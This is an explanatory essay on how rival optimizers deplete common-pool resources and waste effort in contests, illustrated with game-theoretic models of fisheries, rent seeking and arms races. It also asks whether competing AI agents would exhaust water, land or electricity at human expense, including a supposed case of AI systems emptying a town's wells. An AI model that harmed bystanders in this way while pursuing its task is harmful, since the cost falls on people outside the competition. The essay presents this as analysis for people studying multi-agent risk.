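# How rival optimizers deplete shared resources and waste effort, and whether AI systems would do so at human expense

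## Depletion, waste and the question about AI systems

Decision-makers often draw on the same resource or compete for the same prize. Fishing fleets share a sea, companies lobby for a single licence, and neighbouring states arm against each other. Such rivals may together take a resource faster than it renews itself, or spend effort competing for a prize that the competition does not make any larger. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have studied these processes largely separately. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow from their work because programs now trade, bid and plan in environments they share with one another and with people.

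Evenly matched rivals can waste effort and harm bystanders even when neither gains ground. When two equally strong teams pull on a rope, it stays on its mark because its position depends on the difference between their pulls, but the energy they burn depends on the sum. If both teams train for a year and pull much harder, the rope still does not move and they burn more energy. If they are pulling on somebody's lawn, the contest also ruins the turf of an owner who joined neither team.

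### Basic terms

An optimizer is anything that selects actions or designs to score higher on some objective. A trading program that adjusts its bids to raise its profit is an optimizer, and so is a population of bacteria in which the variants that leave more descendants spread, although no bacterium intends anything. Optimizers can be very simple. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, David Manheim (2018) recalls two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

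Much of the conflict between optimizers is over common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and of which one user's take leaves less for the others. The groundwater under a valley of farms is an example, since nobody can wall off an aquifer and each well lowers the water beneath the neighbouring fields. Open access means that anyone may draw on a resource and nobody limits the total, as in a stretch of ocean without fishing rules. A pasture on which a village council sets the number of cattle is still a common-pool resource, but access to it is not open. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained in 1975 that economists treated every kind of common property as open access, even though communities had managed land and water under shared ownership since prehistory.

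An externality is a harm or benefit to someone whose interests the decision-maker does not count. For example, a factory that pipes its waste into a river harms people who swim downstream. Externalities also arise between competitors. A fisherman who catches an extra tonne of fish leaves fewer for other fishermen, but does not count their loss.

The standard prediction for such cases comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It is that participants will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own. For example, two shops on one street may both stay open until midnight because either would lose customers by closing early alone, even though both owners would rather go home at eight.

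Economists judge how bad an equilibrium is by comparing it with the choice of a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the total payoff of a stated group. A planner who counted only the two shopkeepers would close both shops at eight, but one who also counted the late customers might leave them open. The comparison therefore depends on whose payoffs are counted, which matters a great deal when the competitors are machines and the people affected are not competing.

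Depletion depends partly on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later counts now. A fisherman with a yearly factor of 0.9 values 100 dollars next year the same as 90 dollars today. The lower the factor, the less reason he has to leave fish in the water, even if he has no rivals. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, point out that the sole owner of a fish stock may find it most profitable to sell off the whole stock if money invested elsewhere grows faster than the fish do. Depletion alone is therefore not proof of competition.

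### Three losses that are easy to confuse

One possible loss is depletion, in which a resource's stock falls because users take more than it replaces. The rivals bear this loss themselves through smaller catches later, but one rival alone can do little to prevent it. Jonathan Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes a 1919 report in which two United States government biologists described the situation of an Alaskan salmon canner. He would lose income by sparing fish for spawning and would not protect them, because whatever he spared "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

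A different loss is the effort that rivals burn in a contest, a competition in which each side spends resources to raise its chance or share of a prize, and the spending is lost whoever wins. Suppose two firms want a licence worth 100,000 dollars and each spends 40,000 on lobbyists. The licence is worth exactly what it was worth before, so nothing has been depleted, but 80,000 dollars' worth of skilled work has gone into deciding who holds it. Economists call the share of a prize's value that the contestants together spend on trying to win it rent dissipation. Here it is 80 per cent. (Rent, in this usage, is income above what it costs to obtain.)

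Fisheries can also show this waste, which is one reason people confuse it with depletion. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that lobster landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. The additional traps had brought in no additional lobster, whatever had happened to the stock. Karpoff makes the general point that rivalry can destroy a resource's value while leaving the resource physically intact. Even two fishermen who race each other to the best spot, or to be first to market, use up part of the fishery's value.

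Competition can also harm people who are not competing, as when two armies fight over a province and the farmers lose their harvest. The rivals' own gains and losses are a poor guide to this harm, because outsiders can gain when the rivals lose. In a price war between two bakeries, profits fall and customers pay less for bread. If the bakeries then agree to fix prices, they recover their profits at the customers' expense. An agreement that ends waste among rivals therefore helps outsiders only if the rivalry was hurting them.

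One case can involve all of these losses. A trawler fleet racing for a shrinking cod stock reduces its own later catches, burns fuel to arrive first, and may leave a coastal village without fish to catch from shore. But a remedy for one loss may not reduce the others. A cap on the total catch can stop the stock from shrinking without ending the race, because boats still gain by reaching the fish before the fleet hits the cap and the season closes.

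### Depletion and overload

Demand can also exceed a resource's capacity at a given moment without depleting it. This is overload, and it ends when demand falls. On a hot evening, a town's taps may run weakly because every garden sprinkler is on, but the pressure is back by midnight. If the same town pumps its aquifer faster than rain refills it, the water table drops, and turning off the sprinklers at midnight does not bring it back up. A rough test is to imagine that all use stops. Service returns almost at once after an overload, whereas a depleted resource needs time to regrow, and never recovers if it does not renew itself.

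Overload and depletion call for different responses. Higher prices at peak hours, queues or additional capacity can deal with overload. Overload today doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow, but depletion does, so a limit on depletion has to be tighter the later it is set. The same problem can involve both. A power grid under excessive demand is overloaded, but if the operator meets that demand by burning more gas, it also depletes a stock of fuel. Claims about the electricity and water use of computing often mix the two, so it is necessary to check whether each claim concerns a capacity or a stock.

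### Where the ideas came from

The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd described cattle on an overgrazed common field in *Two lectures on the checks to population* (1833). The biologist Garrett Hardin took the example from him for his essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (*Science*, 1968). In the essay, each herdsman keeps adding animals because he gains the whole value of each one and bears only part of the damage to the pasture. Hardin was mainly arguing for population control. The legal historian Stuart Banner shows in *Common Ownership Before Hardin* that the idea of overuse under common ownership was centuries old when Hardin wrote and already familiar in Lloyd's time.

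Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called "depletion" or "overexploitation" in fisheries reflected the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Because nobody owns the fish, new boats keep arriving until the income from fishing only just covers its cost. Karpoff thinks Hardin's later and far more famous version set the subject back, because Hardin blamed growing numbers pressing on a fixed carrying capacity, where Gordon had identified the missing right to exclude others. Applied to AI, Hardin's account would lead us to worry about how many systems there are, and Gordon's to ask who, if anyone, can keep them out of a shared resource.

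The study of contests over a fixed prize also began with a puzzle. By the 1960s, economists who measured the harm from monopolies and tariffs kept getting very small estimates. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that they had left out the resources people spend to gain or prevent transfers. A theft only moves a radio from one owner to another, but burglars put time and tools into stealing radios, and owners then put resources into locks and guards. Economists now call the pursuit of such transfers rent seeking. Under the definition in *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012), transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them.

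The biologist Leigh Van Valen reached a similar idea from the fossil record. He found that the probability of extinction within a group of species stays roughly constant over time, so species do not seem to become safer the longer their group has been adapting. In a 1973 paper, he explained that their competitors, predators and parasites adapt too. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. According to UChicago News' *Leigh Van Valen, evolutionary theorist and paleobiology pioneer, 1935-2010*, several leading journals rejected the paper, and he printed it on the first page of a journal he had founded.

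Red Queen dynamics have since come to mean any continual adaptation by rivals that leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Van Valen's extinction data do not measure the resources this adaptation uses. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, illustrates that use of resources with a forest. Each tree gains light by outgrowing its neighbours, so all the trees grow taller, and on average each gathers the same sunlight as before while using more resources to hold itself up.

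The corresponding idea in international politics is the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to be safer make the other less safe, so both arm even though neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. In 1978 Robert Jervis worked out that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and neither side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

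### The question about AI

Would several capable AI systems, competing with one another, deplete resources that people need? This question is narrower than whether such systems would harm people, and different from whether they would waste their own resources. Two trading programs that outbid each other until neither makes a profit lose money for their owners, but other people may never notice. Other people lose if the systems compete for something people also use, such as land or fresh water, or consume it in order to compete, as when each side keeps adding computers that run on a shared supply of electricity. Even then, the harm occurs only if no one limits total use, whether a government, the systems' owners or the systems themselves.

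Manheim's paper contains an early treatment of how AI systems might fall into such situations. In one of his models, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, then spend what remains on exploiting their shares. The bidding is zero-sum, since one agent's gain is another's loss, and it leaves the agents less money for productive use. Even agents that all want the same outcome waste money this way if nothing coordinates them. He compares it to scientists losing research time to writing competing grant applications. In another model, each agent adjusts only the quantity it can see, and the total crosses a threshold beyond which everyone is worse off. Similarly, fishing communities in separate regions might each watch their local waters while the whole fish population collapses.

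These models describe losses to the agents themselves. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. By that definition, a group of AI systems that flourished while emptying a town's wells would not count as a failure. Whether AI systems would deplete resources at human expense therefore needs separate evidence, and the kinds of evidence available differ greatly in strength.

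In a model, a researcher states what each party wants and can do, and derives what follows. The derivation can be valid even if the assumptions are wrong. Li and colleagues describe how overuse is the only equilibrium when the simplest game of shared use is played once, but if sufficiently patient players repeat the game without end, there are also equilibria in which everyone holds back. We can therefore use models to learn which facts about AI systems would matter (how patient they are, whether they meet again, what they can observe of each other), but we have to establish those facts by other means.

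Experiments can supply some of them. An experimenter can change one condition, such as the size of the group or whether its members are allowed to talk, and attribute the difference in the outcome to that change. But the stakes are small, and the experimenter has written the rules. Results from experiments with AI agents are also specific to one model and its instructions, and the model's successor may behave differently.

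Records such as catch statistics and military budgets cover decades and real stakes, and evidence of this kind has already led to one correction of the theory. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that governed their shared resources well without the outside force that the simple models seemed to require. But several causes act at once in such records, and they are hard to separate. A fish stock may shrink because boats raced for it, because the water warmed, or because a government subsidised the boats. The optimizers in these records are also people, who have to consider neighbours, reputations and courts.

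Measurements of programs already in use are more relevant in one respect, because the competitors are software and the money is real. But they mostly cover what trading programs spend competing with each other and what other traders lose to them, so it is hard to infer from them how AI systems would use water or farmland.

Claims about systems more capable than any that exist rest on argument alone. Manheim judged in 2018 that the failures seen by then had been minimally disruptive. He expected worse from more sophisticated agents, because every agent works with a simplified picture of the others, and the simplifications multiply as the agents grow more complex. He also notes, following Ostrom, that parties can limit overuse only if they see the conflict coming and can devise a reliable mechanism to contain it. More capable systems might be better at both, so the growth in ability that makes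 a contest more wasteful could also make it easier to stop.

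## How independent users run down a shared stock

### One round of taking

Suppose n users draw on one resource at the same time, and none can see what the others take. A user who takes an amount x earns x(a − bX), where X is the total taken by all users. Here a is the value of a unit when users take almost nothing, and b is how much each additional unit lowers the value of every unit. On a fishing ground, x might be hours of fishing, since each extra hour makes the others slightly less productive.

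Together the users earn X(a − bX). This peaks at X = a/(2b), where a social planner who counted only the users would stop. A user who decides alone gains a − bX from one more unit but loses bx, because the extra unit lowers the return on the x units this user already takes. The user stops when the gain equals the loss. If all users are alike, each takes X/n, and solving a − bX = bX/n gives an equilibrium total of (n/(n+1))(a/b).

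With two or more users, the equilibrium total exceeds the best total, a/2b, because each of the n users bears only 1/n of the harm it causes, as Li and colleagues note. The group earns a²/4b at the best total and na²/(b(n+1)²) at the equilibrium. It therefore keeps 4n/(n+1)² of the possible surplus, whatever the values of a and b. This share is 89 per cent for two users, 64 per cent for four and 33 per cent for ten.

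*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tests language models on a game of this kind with four players, a = 2.3 and b = 0.025. The players earn the most as a group when they take 46 tokens in total. Each then takes 11.5 and earns 13.2. In equilibrium each takes 18.4, for a total of 73.6, and earns 8.5. Returns fall to zero at a total of 92.

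An informal promise to take 11.5 each would not hold in a single round. If three players kept it, the fourth would earn the most by taking 28.75. It would earn 20.7 instead of 13.2, while the other three would drop to 8.3 each and the group's total would fall.

Self-interest also limits the overuse. A player who already takes 18.4 tokens would gain 0.46 from the next one and lose 0.46 on the tokens it already has, so it stops. Ten players would take 83.6 in total and a hundred would take 91.1, still short of 92. As the group grows, nearly all of the profit disappears. But the game has no stock that carries over from one round to the next, so it models wasted earnings, not depletion.

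### A stock that grows back

The usual model of regrowth is logistic. If B is the stock, K is the most the habitat can support, and r is the growth rate when animals are few, the stock grows by rB(1 − B/K) a year. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because few animals are breeding, and when it is close to K, because food or space runs short. Growth is fastest when the stock is half of K, where it equals rK/4 a year. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount users can take every year without shrinking the stock.

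In a lake that can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, with r = 0.4, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year, so users could take that much every year indefinitely. At either 900 or 100 tonnes, the stock grows by only 36 tonnes a year. A steady catch of 36 tonnes a year could therefore come from a nearly full lake or a nearly empty one, and users could not tell which from the catch figures alone.

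Fixing the catch at the maximum is also risky. If a bad winter cuts the stock from 500 tonnes to 400, growth falls to 96 tonnes a year. A fleet that keeps taking 100 removes more than the lake replaces, so the stock shrinks, growth slows, and the shortfall widens every year until the fish are gone.

Real fleets usually catch less as fish become scarce. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, which combines Gordon's open-access economics with logistic growth, each boat catches a constant fraction of the stock each year. Suppose that in this lake the fraction is 1 per cent, a boat costs 10,000 dollars a year to run, and fish sell for 5,000 dollars a tonne. A single owner who wanted the largest steady profit would run 16 boats. The stock would settle at 600 tonnes, and the boats would land 96 tonnes a year for an annual profit of 320,000 dollars.

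Under open access this can't last. Each of the 16 boats catches six tonnes worth 30,000 dollars, three times what the boat costs to run, so more boats come. They stop coming when there are 32, because the stock has then fallen to 200 tonnes and each boat catches two tonnes, just enough to cover its running cost. The fleet has doubled, the total catch has fallen by a third to 64 tonnes, and the profit is zero.

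The doubling does not depend on these numbers. If one boat catches a fraction q of the stock, fish sell at price p and a boat costs c, then open-access effort is (r/q)(1 − c/pqK) and profit-maximising effort is exactly half that. This is because, once the stock has settled, profit per boat falls linearly as boats are added, as the return per token did in the one-round game. Open access corresponds to the total of 92 in that game, and the single owner to 46. If four companies had the lake to themselves and each maximised its own long-run profit, they would run four-fifths of the open-access fleet, or about 26 boats.

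Open access leaves a stock of c/pq, so the cost of fishing protects the remaining fish. If better engines and sonar cut the cost of a boat to 1,000 dollars, boats would keep coming until only 20 tonnes were left. If fishing cost nothing, the stock would fall to zero. A higher price for fish has the same effect as a lower cost. In Dasgupta's model, which includes human population growth, an unmanaged commons can also tip into ruin when harvesting becomes cheaper, the ecosystem's productivity crashes, or the human population overshoots.

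A sole owner who discounts future profits also keeps a smaller stock. Li and colleagues show that an owner who values future profits as much as present ones keeps the stock at the profit-maximising level, 600 tonnes in this lake, and that the more the owner discounts future profits, the closer the stock gets to the open-access level of 200 tonnes.

### The great fish war

In the Gordon-Schaefer model, fishers arrive when there is money to make and do not plan ahead. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) instead models two countries that plan ahead, each taking account of what the other catches and how the catch changes the stock. Levhari and Mirman had in mind the international disputes over fishing rights of the time. Koji Okuguchi extended the model to any number of countries in 1981.

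The stock is expressed as a fraction of its unfished level. If a fraction s remains when the fishing season ends, the next season starts with s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, for example, a stock of 25 per cent grows back to 50 per cent. Each country values its catch at the logarithm of its size, so a given percentage increase is worth the same whether the catch is large or small. Each country also discounts each later season by the factor β.

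A country then weighs a larger catch now against leaving more fish in the water. Leaving 1 per cent more raises next season's stock by α per cent, the following season's by α² per cent, and so on. If every country always takes a constant fraction of the stock, future catches rise by the same percentages. If a 1 per cent larger catch today is worth 1, these future gains, discounted and added up, are worth αβ + (αβ)² + … = αβ/(1 − αβ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the sum is about 0.905, so each country fishes until the remaining stock is about 0.905 times its own catch.

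A country fishing alone divides the stock between one catch and a remainder 0.905 times as large, which leaves 47.5 per cent in the water. When four countries fish the same stock, it has to supply four equal catches and a remainder 0.905 times the size of one of them, so only 18 per cent is left. With n countries, the share left is αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ). *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) derives an equivalent expression.

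| Countries | Each country's catch, share of stock | Left in the water | Total yearly catch in the long run, compared with one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% | 86% |
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% | 31% |

The last column shows the result once the stock has settled. With α = 0.5, the long-run stock at the start of a season, as a fraction of its unfished level, equals the share of fish left in the water each season. With four countries, the stock settles at 18 per cent of its unfished level and stays there without disappearing. Together, the four catch 60 per cent of what one country would catch alone. Each would be better off if all of them fished less.

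*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the same harvest shares by two methods but says that the stock must tend to zero because there is no reason to save any. That doesn't follow from the growth rule. A stock at 1 per cent of its natural level would be at 10 per cent a season later if nobody fished, and even with four countries fishing it would recover to about 4 per cent. The survival of the fish in this model depends on this rapid recovery, which few real animals could achieve. Alderborn and Marín-Solano also point out that with logarithmic payoffs a catch of zero is infinitely bad, so every country has a strong reason to keep some fish for later.

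### Hardin's claim of inevitable ruin

A herdsman on a pasture open to everyone may ignore the harm an extra animal does to his neighbours, but he still pays for the animal himself. If that cost climbs quickly as his herd grows, the number of cattle levels off before the grass is gone. Hardin wrote in "The Tragedy of the Commons" that "Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush" on such a pasture, and many readers have taken this as a proof that shared resources always collapse. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected in 1982 that it would be hard to find a passage of similar fame "containing as many errors".

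Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, conclude that when the private cost is negligible, the outcome depends on whether newcomers can enter. If anyone can, users keep arriving while there is a profit, as Hardin supposed. A fixed group of users is harder to predict, because each user acts on what it expects the others to do, and several sets of expectations can be self-fulfilling.

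Suppose ten fishermen share a bay, and each has enough boats to catch a fifth of the fish in a week. If each expects the other nine to fish at full capacity, he expects the bay to be empty within the week whatever he does, so he has no reason to hold back. Everyone fishing at full capacity is therefore an equilibrium. Gerhard Sorger's *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (1998) proves that maximal exploitation is an equilibrium when there are enough players. If the resource is productive enough, there are also infinitely many other equilibria. These all involve some overuse, but for any given length of time, some of them keep the stock close to the efficient level for that long.

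In equilibrium, users can even take less than a planner would and leave the stock too large. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) gives an example from games of the Levhari-Mirman type in which users respond only to the current stock, not to past behaviour. The users' payoffs in these games were still always below what they could have reached together, so a plentiful stock does not prove that its users are managing it well.

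Akao and Sorger's own theorem goes further, showing that almost any path of a resource over time, whether it ends in a steady stock or in ruin, is an equilibrium of some game with standard economic properties. This refutes the claim that ruin is inevitable, but it doesn't make every outcome equally likely. Akao and Sorger choose the path first and then construct preferences to fit it, and the users in their games can value the stock itself as well as what they take from it. To make those preferences well behaved in every case, Akao and Sorger also have to assume that users are very impatient. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which outcome to expect from a particular fishery.

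### Patience, punishment and agreements

Users can also hold back when they can respond to one another's past behaviour. In the four-player token game, suppose everyone takes 11.5 tokens each round until somebody takes more, and from then on everyone takes the equilibrium amount of 18.4. A user who breaks the agreement earns 20.7 once and 8.5 in every later round, instead of 13.2 every round. In general, according to Li and colleagues, users keep such an agreement when their discount factor is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from breaking it, R the payoff from keeping it and P the payoff after it collapses.

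This is 0.61 for four players, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred, so a larger group needs much more patience. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. Taking 18.4 tokens in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Patience can matter even without punishment, because patient users leave more of the stock for their own later use. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated how self-interested users would treat a shared energy reserve, as a benchmark for an experiment with AI agents. The reserve survived at a discount factor of 0.95 and ran down at lower ones, which represent less patient users. Impatience can also reduce depletion, an effect these models leave out. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study of fishermen in Zanzibar in which the less patient ones exploited the fishery less, possibly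 because they had invested less in equipment.

Threats of permanent punishment are also fragile. If the stock falls after a cold spring, users may mistake the poor season for cheating and abandon an agreement that everyone kept. Overfishing to punish a cheat also hurts the punishers, so once somebody has cheated, everyone may prefer to forgive and start again. A country that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out when threats based on past behaviour can support an efficient outcome in the fish war itself. Because the parties might forgive a cheat, he also looked for threats that they would not want to renegotiate.

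A fine avoids some of this because only the cheat pays it. Li and colleagues show that a fine deters overuse if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds T − R, which is 7.4 in the token game. A fine of 15 is enough if observers catch half of all cheats, but it has to be about 75 if they catch one in ten. Frequent checks allow smaller penalties, which fits Elinor Ostrom's finding that long-lasting communities often punish a first offence lightly.

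But checking for rule-breaking takes effort. Franz Weissing and Ostrom modelled an irrigation channel where an upstream farmer can steal water and a downstream farmer can watch. There is usually no stable outcome in which the upstream farmer never steals or the downstream farmer always watches, so the first steals some of the time and the second watches some of the time. A heavier fine may reduce stealing less than expected, because the downstream farmer responds by watching less often.

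Countries might instead sign an agreement to fish as a single party. If all four countries in the fish war do so, each takes 13 per cent of the stock a season and 47.5 per cent stays in the water. If one country then quits the agreement and the other three keep to it, the three cut their catches to about 11 per cent each, the country that quit takes 34 per cent, and only 31 per cent stays in the water. The country that quit loses something because the stock is smaller, but it gains much more from its larger share.

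Alderborn and Marín-Solano report that in the standard model, with all countries choosing at the same time, no agreement of more than two members survives this temptation. But they find that an agreement among all countries can be stable if the countries give enough extra weight to the present season over all later ones. A lower discount factor between later seasons makes cooperation harder, so short-sightedness can help or hinder it, depending on its form.

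### One restrained group among greedy ones

The users so far have all been alike, but *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models different populations sharing a resource. One population has a policy, such as a subsidy for low consumption, that would sustain the resource if nobody else used it. The other populations are greedy, meaning that their members always gain more from high consumption than from low. The leaders of each greedy population choose how intensively it extracts, and the population's benefit is its extraction rate multiplied by the level at which the resource settles.

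If the greedy populations together extract the resource faster than the restrained population can restore it when all its members consume little, the resource collapses whatever policy the restrained population follows. Below that limit, the restrained population may be able to compensate, but more of its members must consume little. With the rates in the paper's numerical example, 29 per cent of them must do so when there are no greedy populations. As greedy extraction approaches the limit, nearly all of them must consume little.

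The greedy leaders have a reason to stay within the limit, since a ruined resource is worth nothing to them either. For any finite number of greedy populations, Vahmian and Paarporn find one equilibrium in which all of them extract at the same rate and the resource survives. They also find infinitely many equilibria in which it collapses. If the other populations already extract enough to ruin the resource, one population's leaders cannot save it by cutting back, so they gain nothing by trying.

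In the equilibrium where the resource survives, how much remains as greedy populations multiply depends on the restrained population's policy, specifically on whether its members do better by saving when the resource is almost exhausted and their neighbours are saving. In the paper's example, a strong incentive to save holds the resource at about 28 per cent of full abundance however many greedy populations there are. With a weaker incentive, the resource declines at first and then levels off at about 9 per cent. If members would do better by consuming heavily under those conditions, the resource dwindles towards zero as more greedy populations join. In all of these cases, each greedy population's own benefit shrinks towards zero.

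## How contests and arms races consume resources

### Tullock's contest

Rivals can spend most of what they stand to gain on competing for it, even when they deplete no shared resource. In 1980 Tullock proposed a model of how much they spend, in which n rivals compete for a prize worth V and none gets its spending back. A rival that spends x wins with probability x^r divided by the sum of x^r over all rivals.

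The exponent r measures how much spending affects the chance of winning. When r = 0, spending makes no difference. When r = 1, the contest is a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket, so a rival that spends twice as much as its only opponent is twice as likely to win. When r = 2, the same rival is four times as likely to win.

If a rival spends x dollars and has a chance p of winning, one more dollar raises that chance by about rp(1 − p)/x, where r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. The rival keeps adding dollars until that increase, multiplied by the prize's value V, equals one dollar. In equilibrium, n identical rivals all spend the same amount, so p is 1/n and the condition becomes Vr(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each therefore spends r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend r(n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

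For a prize of 100 dollars and r = 1, two rivals spend 25 dollars each. If one of them spent 26, its chance of winning would rise to 50.98 per cent, which is worth 98 cents but costs a dollar. If it spent 24, it would save a dollar but lose 1.02 dollars in expected winnings. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and their odds are the same as if neither had spent anything. Ten rivals spend 9 dollars each, or 90 in total. Each wins 10 dollars on average, for a net gain of one dollar.

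If two rivals for a 100-dollar prize agreed to spend a dollar each, they would still have even odds, and each would make an average profit of 49 dollars. But if one then raised its spending to 9 dollars, it would win nine times out of ten, and its expected profit would rise to 81 dollars while the other's fell to 9. Both therefore have a reason to break the agreement unless something enforces it.

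The formula holds as long as r is no greater than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, total spending under the formula would exceed the prize, and each rival would do better to stay out. But if they all stayed out, any one of them could win by spending a dollar. Each rival therefore picks its spending at random, so that the others cannot predict it. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, derive from earlier proofs that identical contestants then spend the whole prize between them on average, so each expects to keep nothing.

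If r grows without limit, the highest spender is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers pay their bids too. With two bidders and a prize of 100 dollars, each bids at random, and every amount between 0 and 100 is equally likely. A bid of 60 dollars wins 60 per cent of the time, so it earns 60 dollars on average and costs 60. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even, so neither bidder can do better by bidding differently. Together they pay 100 dollars on average, and half the time they pay more than the prize is worth. People in laboratory contests often spend more than these models predict.

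### What raises and lowers the waste

Rivals waste less of the prize when the cost of additional effort rises steeply. Suppose the chance of winning is proportional to effort, and doubling the effort quadruples its cost. A formula in Frankel and Kartik (2026), *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, implies that two rivals then waste 25 per cent of the prize, compared with 50 per cent if cost were proportional to effort, and that they never waste more than half however many others join.

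Making a contest harder doesn't reduce wasted effort when rivals compete to show who is ablest. Frankel and Kartik model candidates who prove their ability through effort, such as studying for an exam, with a job going to whoever appears best. Candidates attempt less when the exam is harder, but what they attempt takes more effort. If the exam becomes harder for everyone in the same proportion, these effects cancel exactly and the total waste stays the same. The waste falls if there are fewer candidates or more jobs, or if able candidates have a larger advantage over weaker ones in the effort they need.

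In theory, inequality between rivals also reduces spending. Suppose two rivals compete for 100 dollars with r = 1, but one gets only a quarter as much effective effort from each dollar as the other. A formula in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) implies that each spends 16 dollars, whereas equal rivals would each spend 25. The weaker rival spends less because it has little chance of winning, and the stronger spends less because it can win 80 per cent of the time without spending much.

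Evidence from professional darts supports only half of this prediction. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 matches from 2010 to 2020, using the random draw that pairs stronger players with weaker ones. The larger the gap in ability, the worse the weaker player performed, but the stronger player performed moderately better rather than easing off. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close matches, or play harder against weak opponents because they would regret losing to them. Darts scores don't measure what players put into preparing, so the study can't show how much effort they wasted, but it gives some reason to doubt that strong competitors relax against weak rivals.

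Rivals can also waste more when they see what others have already spent. According to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), when r = 1, three rivals who move in turn and see all earlier spending together spend 79 per cent of the prize's value, compared with 67 per cent if they choose at the same time. An early mover spends extra to discourage later ones, but they cut back by less than it added.

Many rivalries consist of several battles, as in litigation with repeated appeals or American presidential primaries. An early loss can discourage the loser from trying hard later. Take a best-of-three contest for 100 dollars in which each battle follows Tullock's rule with r = 1. The rivals spend 16.4 dollars each on the first battle. The loser now has to win twice in a row and spends only 4.7 dollars on the second battle. The leader spends 14.1 dollars and has a three-in-four chance of winning the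 contest in that battle. If the trailing rival wins the second battle, both spend 25 dollars on the third. The expected total is 64 dollars, which is more than the 50 that a single battle would cost but well short of the prize.

Adding more battles to a contest never leads rivals to use up the prize's full value competing for it. Deng, Fu and colleagues prove that in a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, the share used up stays below a fixed ceiling however large the required lead. They find a similar ceiling for best-of contests. In both formats, an early win counts as much as a late one, so a lead can build up until the other side practically gives up.

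Rivals use up nearly all of the prize's value in fighting for it when leads are fragile. Suppose that each battle might be followed by the tug-of-war restarting from the middle. If the lead needed to win is large, the trailing side always has a reason to keep fighting, and the leader can never relax. The same happens if a side has to win many battles in a row. Deng, Fu and colleagues show that rivals use up almost the whole prize exactly when each of them is almost certain to come close to defeat before the end. They apply this to markets in which new technology repeatedly reopens the competition, as smartphones did after Nokia had dominated ordinary mobile phones. Rapid technical change can therefore make a contest more wasteful, because no lead lasts long enough to discourage the trailing side.

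### Resource contention between AI agents

In Manheim's bidding model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, then exploit it with the money they have left. Each agent's share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids. This is Tullock's rule with r = 1, except that the agents divide the prize instead of one agent winning all of it.

Manheim does not specify how much an agent can produce from its share, so the size of the loss depends on what we assume. Suppose each agent starts with 100 dollars, and its output is its share multiplied by the money it has left. Two agents who each maximise their own output bid 33 dollars each and produce 67 units in total. If both had bid one dollar, they would have received the same half shares and produced 99. Ten agents bid 47 dollars each and produce 53 units in total, so they lose almost half of what they could have made.

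Agents that shared all their goals would not waste resources on bidding in this example if they understood their situation. If both wanted the largest total output, either could raise it by cutting its own bid and leaving more of the resource to the other, so bids would fall until they were negligible. Manheim argues that agents with shared goals would still waste resources if they acted without explicit coordination or prior knowledge of one another. An agent that doesn't know its rival's goals may bid high to keep the resource from being misused, even though the rival would have used it for the same purpose.

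Agents with the same goal can also overspend because they misjudge each other's abilities. Suppose the two agents are equally productive, but each believes it is twice as productive as the other. Each then bids 20 dollars because it thinks controlling more of the resource would better serve their common goal, and total output falls to 80. Manheim argues that when abilities do differ, a less capable agent may harm its own goal by capturing a resource it can't use well. Exchanging reliable information would prevent much of this waste, but agents with different goals would still conflict over how to use the resource.

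The model also assumes that every bid is lost. This is true if bidding consumes labour, electricity or computing time, but if the agents pay cash to the resource's owner, somebody else can still use the money. The model cannot represent depletion because it treats the resource as fixed.

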